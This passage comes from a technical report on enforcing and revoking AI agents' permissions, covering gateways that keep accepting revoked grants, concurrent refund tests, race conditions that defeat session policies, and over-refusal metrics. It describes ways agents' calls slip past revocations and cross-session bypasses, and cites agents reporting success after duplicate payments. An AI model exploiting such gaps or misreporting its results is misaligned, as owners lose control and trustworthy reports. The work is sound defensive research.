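Liu and colleagues built a system with eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for relaying revocations to four gateways. They then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it appeared to the sender to have succeeded. The receiver's four gateways did not receive it, and 112 of 225 calls took effect. They counted the files and database rows that the calls had created rather than relying on the gateways' replies.

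Just under half of the calls got through because half of the gateways were cut off, so this share doesn't estimate how often such faults occur. In another test, a live agent chose its own calls. With the connections intact, it made 31 calls after the revocation, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation wasn't delivered, the agent made 344 calls, which caused 145 changes. It completed only 4 of its 60 tasks, so this is evidence about access, not about useful work.

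Liu and colleagues also wrote a monitor that can report a revocation as complete, partial, indeterminate or violated. They tried it on eight scripted cases, and the revocation was complete in only one. A rule that treated a stored message as completion was wrong in the other seven. A rule that waited for a receipt from every gateway was wrong in five, because it ignored both missing evidence about effects and violations that had already happened. The monitor made no errors, although its designers had chosen the cases. A late receipt can't erase a violation that the monitor has recorded.

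A "complete" result from the monitor covers only a fixed list of gateways and calls over a fixed period. An auditor should ask for that list, because a gateway missing from it could still accept the old permission.

### Forty instances and ten actions

Suppose 40 agent instances share a grant that allows ten refunds. The operator declares D = 0, so no refund may go through after the owner withdraws the grant. The test uses scripted clients instead of language models because the limits have to hold whatever a model decides, and because scripts let the tester control the order of events.

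1. Start 40 clients with valid credentials. Each passes the ordinary permission check, then waits just before sending its refund request.
2. Start five more clients under a separate grant from another owner.
3. Let the 40 clients through one at a time until the payment service's log shows r refunds.
4. Revoke their grant and wait for confirmation.
5. Release all the remaining clients at once, including the five under the other grant.
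6. Wait until every retry, lease and queued job must have ended, then count the refunds in the log.

The tester repeats this for every r from 0 to 10, with a fresh grant each time, and runs it once more without a revocation. After a revocation, the log must contain exactly r refunds under the first grant and all five under the other. Without a revocation, it must contain exactly ten under the first grant. More than ten would exceed the limit, and fewer would mean the service had refused legitimate refunds.

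The agents' reports can't replace the log, since the agents in Li's tests usually reported success even after a duplicate payment. The log could also be incomplete, so the tester should compare it with the balances of the test accounts.

A test is useful only if a faulty system fails it. The table shows what the log would contain for four versions of the payment service when the owner revokes the grant after four refunds:

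| What the service checks at the moment of the refund | Before revocation | After revocation | Run without a revocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The grant and the limit, atomically | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither, because it relies on the earlier check | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Only the limit | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Only the grant | 4 | 0 | 40 |

The version that checks only the grant passes every run with a revocation, because the revocation stops the clients before they can exceed the limit. Its fault appears only in the run without a revocation. The version that checks only the limit looks correct until someone revokes the grant.

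Many real systems can't guarantee D = 0. If a service issues reservations and at most three can be outstanding for the whole grant, the operator can declare D = 3, and the log may then contain up to r + 3 refunds. A bound of one per instance would allow up to 40, though in this example the limit of ten would stop them sooner. Because of that limit, declaring D = 10 here would give the owner no additional guarantee.

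Systems that count actions at intervals also need a margin. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) analyses software that counts unauthorised actions and halts a run when the count reaches B. The last check before the halt can find a count of at most B − 1. If up to m actions can commit before the next check, the total can reach

```
B − 1 + m
```

If the threshold is ten actions and 40 instances can each act once between checks, the total can reach 49. Checking after every action allows only one action between checks and lowers the maximum to ten.

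The scripted order doesn't cover a revocation and a refund that reach the service at almost the same instant. To test this case, the tester sends them together many times with small random delays. The service may put either one first, but no refund under the grant may come after the revocation in the log.

### What zero failures show

Suppose the service goes wrong in a fraction p of these random trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in N of them is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

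```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N
```

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Khan similarly notes that a fault that occurs in 3% of runs has a 4.8% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. *The Irreversibility Budget* gives an upper limit of 1.3% on the failure rate after 300 clean runs, which matches a slightly more cautious formula. A tester would need about three million clean trials to show that fewer than one revocation in a million fails.

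The calculation applies only when the trials can differ. Repeating a scripted order 3,000 times tests only that order. Liu and colleagues ran their cut-connection test 60 times and got 112 effects each time, and they do not treat those runs as 60 samples. The calculated rate also holds only for the delays used in the test, and an attacker who can choose the timing may succeed much more often.

### Test methods and what each can miss

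Forcing the order of events is the quickest way to expose a suspected race. In Zhu and Wang's tests, the cancellation went out only after the worker reported that its effect was ready, and the effect happened only after the acknowledgement arrived, so every run tested the dangerous order. The method misses orders that nobody thought of, and a tester usually can't pause another company's service halfway through a request.

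Crashes need separate tests. The tester kills each process just before and just after every step that saves something, restarts it and checks the log for missing or repeated effects. These tests need repeated runs on several machines because the same crash point can give different results. Khan reported a fault in LangGraph in which two pieces of saved state could reach the disk in either order. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the step and duplicated its outside effects, while another recovered correctly. Crash tests also miss failures in which every process survives but the network loses or delays a message.

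Model checking explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach, including states that arise only when events happen in an order that would almost never occur in a test. The number of states grows very quickly. Khan's model of SoundGate had 729 states with two runs and two actions per run, and about 75 million with four runs and three actions per run. A model checker can therefore cover only small cases. The real program may also differ from the model, so Khan put the program into each of the 729 states and tried all 20 possible operations. The program and the model agreed in all 14,580 combinations.

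Linearizability checking uses a record of the start, end and result of every request to the real system. The checker looks for an order in which the service could have handled the requests one at a time and returned the same results. If one request ended before another started, it must come first in that order. No such order exists if two agents each reserve $6 from a $10 budget and both succeed. The check also fails if a refund starts after the service has confirmed that the agent's permission was revoked, and the refund still goes through. If the refund and the revocation overlap, the refund may either succeed or be refused.

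This method finds faults without anyone having to predict them, but only in recorded runs. Requests without a reply make the search harder, because each may have taken effect at any time after it was sent, or never. The checker also tests the service against the rules it is given, so if those rules don't require approval, an unapproved refund passes.

Testers can check whether a set of tests catches faults by planting some on purpose. Khan planted five in SoundGate, such as swapping the results for "release" and "reject". Comparing the program with its model exposed four. The fifth appeared only when a person's decision raced with a cancellation, and a tool that tries every possible ordering of two threads caught it. These results show that the tests can detect the planted faults and similar ones, but not whether they would detect faults that nobody has imagined.

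### An assumption that admissions happen one at a time

Proofs also need this kind of scrutiny, because an assumption can exclude the race that matters. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that judges each action against what agents have already done in the session, so it can forbid combinations of actions that are harmless separately. Muruaga proves that no sequence of approved actions can produce a forbidden outcome if, for each forbidden outcome, the policy lists a pair of actions that the outcome requires.

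The proof starts from the fact that any forbidden outcome needs two particular actions. When an agent requests the second, the first is already in the session's history, so the system refuses the request. The proof holds only if the system finishes admitting one action before it considers the next, an assumption Muruaga states explicitly.

Suppose a policy forbids any session from both changing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier. Two subagents in the same session make requests at the same moment, one to change the details and the other to pay. If the system checks both requests before recording either, neither check finds the other action in the history. Both actions go ahead, and the payment may reach the new account.

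On an idle laptop, Muruaga measured the check at 0.05 milliseconds in a typical case and 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. These times exclude the network and storage, and Muruaga tested only one request at a time. Based on the typical time alone, handling 40 simultaneous requests in turn would take about 2 milliseconds, so a queue looks practical.

A queue for each session would not cover a whole grant either. The system keeps a separate history for each session. In one of Muruaga's own tests, an attacker got past the system by reading data in one session and sending it in another. If the 40 instances run in separate sessions, the rule won't block their combined actions. The policy also has to be complete. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair, the success rate of simulated data thefts rose from zero to 39.9%.

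### Counting legitimate actions refused

A service that refuses everything would pass most of the tests for unauthorised effects. Each result therefore also needs to include the share of legitimate actions that the system refused or left unfinished. In the refund test, this share is based on the ten permitted refunds and the five under the other grant.

Muruaga reports that across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions.

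The tests should also include harmless changes, such as an edit to a customer's phone number while a refund is waiting. A check that compares versions of the whole customer record would refuse that refund. Zheng and colleagues' version check refused most safe actions in this way, and a test without harmless changes would not have revealed the problem.

The operator should set a limit on overhead before the test. D. Liu and colleagues did this in a simulation of 1,000 gateways that compared ways of delivering revocations, with a cap of 8.1 messages per gateway. When a fifth of the messages were suppressed, a method that combined direct notices with separate repairs stayed within the cap and allowed 98% fewer stale calls than regularly reading a log. When half were suppressed, the method needed 9.5 messages per gateway, so they reported it as a failure even though it still allowed few stale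 calls.

### What standards bodies require

An auditor could judge D more easily if a standard set a value for it. So far, NIST, the US standards agency, has sought comments on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which it released on 5 February with comments open until 2 April. In it, NIST asks how organisations should identify agents, control their access, and issue, update and revoke their keys, but it sets no limit on what an agent may do after a revocation. The paper drew over 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference programme that describes NIST's demonstration project as still planned.

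The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, publishes drafts that address parts of the problem. Liu and colleagues mention the Agent Authorization Profile, a draft from February 2026, among proposals that cover delivering revocation notices and canceling delegated permissions. They also describe Global Token Revocation, a proposal for revoking all of a user's tokens at once. It separates accepting a request from completing the revocation, and it includes an optional completion message. This comes close to a truthful stop, but "complete" means that the issuer has revoked the tokens and requires a new login. The proposal doesn't require evidence that every service has begun to refuse the tokens.

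The OpenID Foundation, which has called revocation "largely unsolved" for some delegated tokens, has specifications that define security events and how to deliver them between organisations. The experiment with the cut connection used an implementation of these specifications in Keycloak, an open-source identity server. Liu and colleagues don't treat the result as a fault in Keycloak, because the acknowledgement only guarantees delivery to the receiver.

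According to Muruaga, an OWASP contributor, OWASP's lists of the main risks for language models and agents identify threats but do not define how to enforce permissions while an agent runs. OWASP's AI security verification standard is more relevant, but the proposal on concurrent agents that OWASP accepted concerns races on shared records and does not limit how many effects can occur after a permission is revoked.

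These accounts contain no numerical bound for a whole grant, so for now an owner has to ask the operator for one. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and reached a compatible conclusion, naming run-time enforcement and limits on the combined result of separate actions as the main gaps in agent authorisation.

### Benchmarks for changing permissions

The refund test uses fixed scripts, so it can't show how a live agent's choice of plan affects the permissions it uses. Zhou and Zhang propose benchmarks that would show this. Each task would come with an explicit grant and a separate set of rules for judging the recorded effects. An agent could then complete the task in any authorised way without having to match a model answer.

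The environment would record every access, data transfer and outside action, and would change conditions during the run. It might withdraw a grant while several agents were retrying a request, or drop a restriction when one system converted a policy into a credential for another. The scoring would count blocked requests, unauthorised effects that occurred and permitted plans that the system rejected. A benchmark that compares only the final database, as τ-bench does, can't distinguish these outcomes.

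Zhou and Zhang would also examine permissions that an agent never used. An agent might finish a refund correctly while holding a credential that could have emptied the account, and a record of its actions would not show that. Finally, they would record the system's delay, its token use, and how often it interrupted the user. They have not built such a benchmark. Writing the rules may be the hardest part, because whoever designs a task has to decide in advance which effects its grant allows under every change they introduce.
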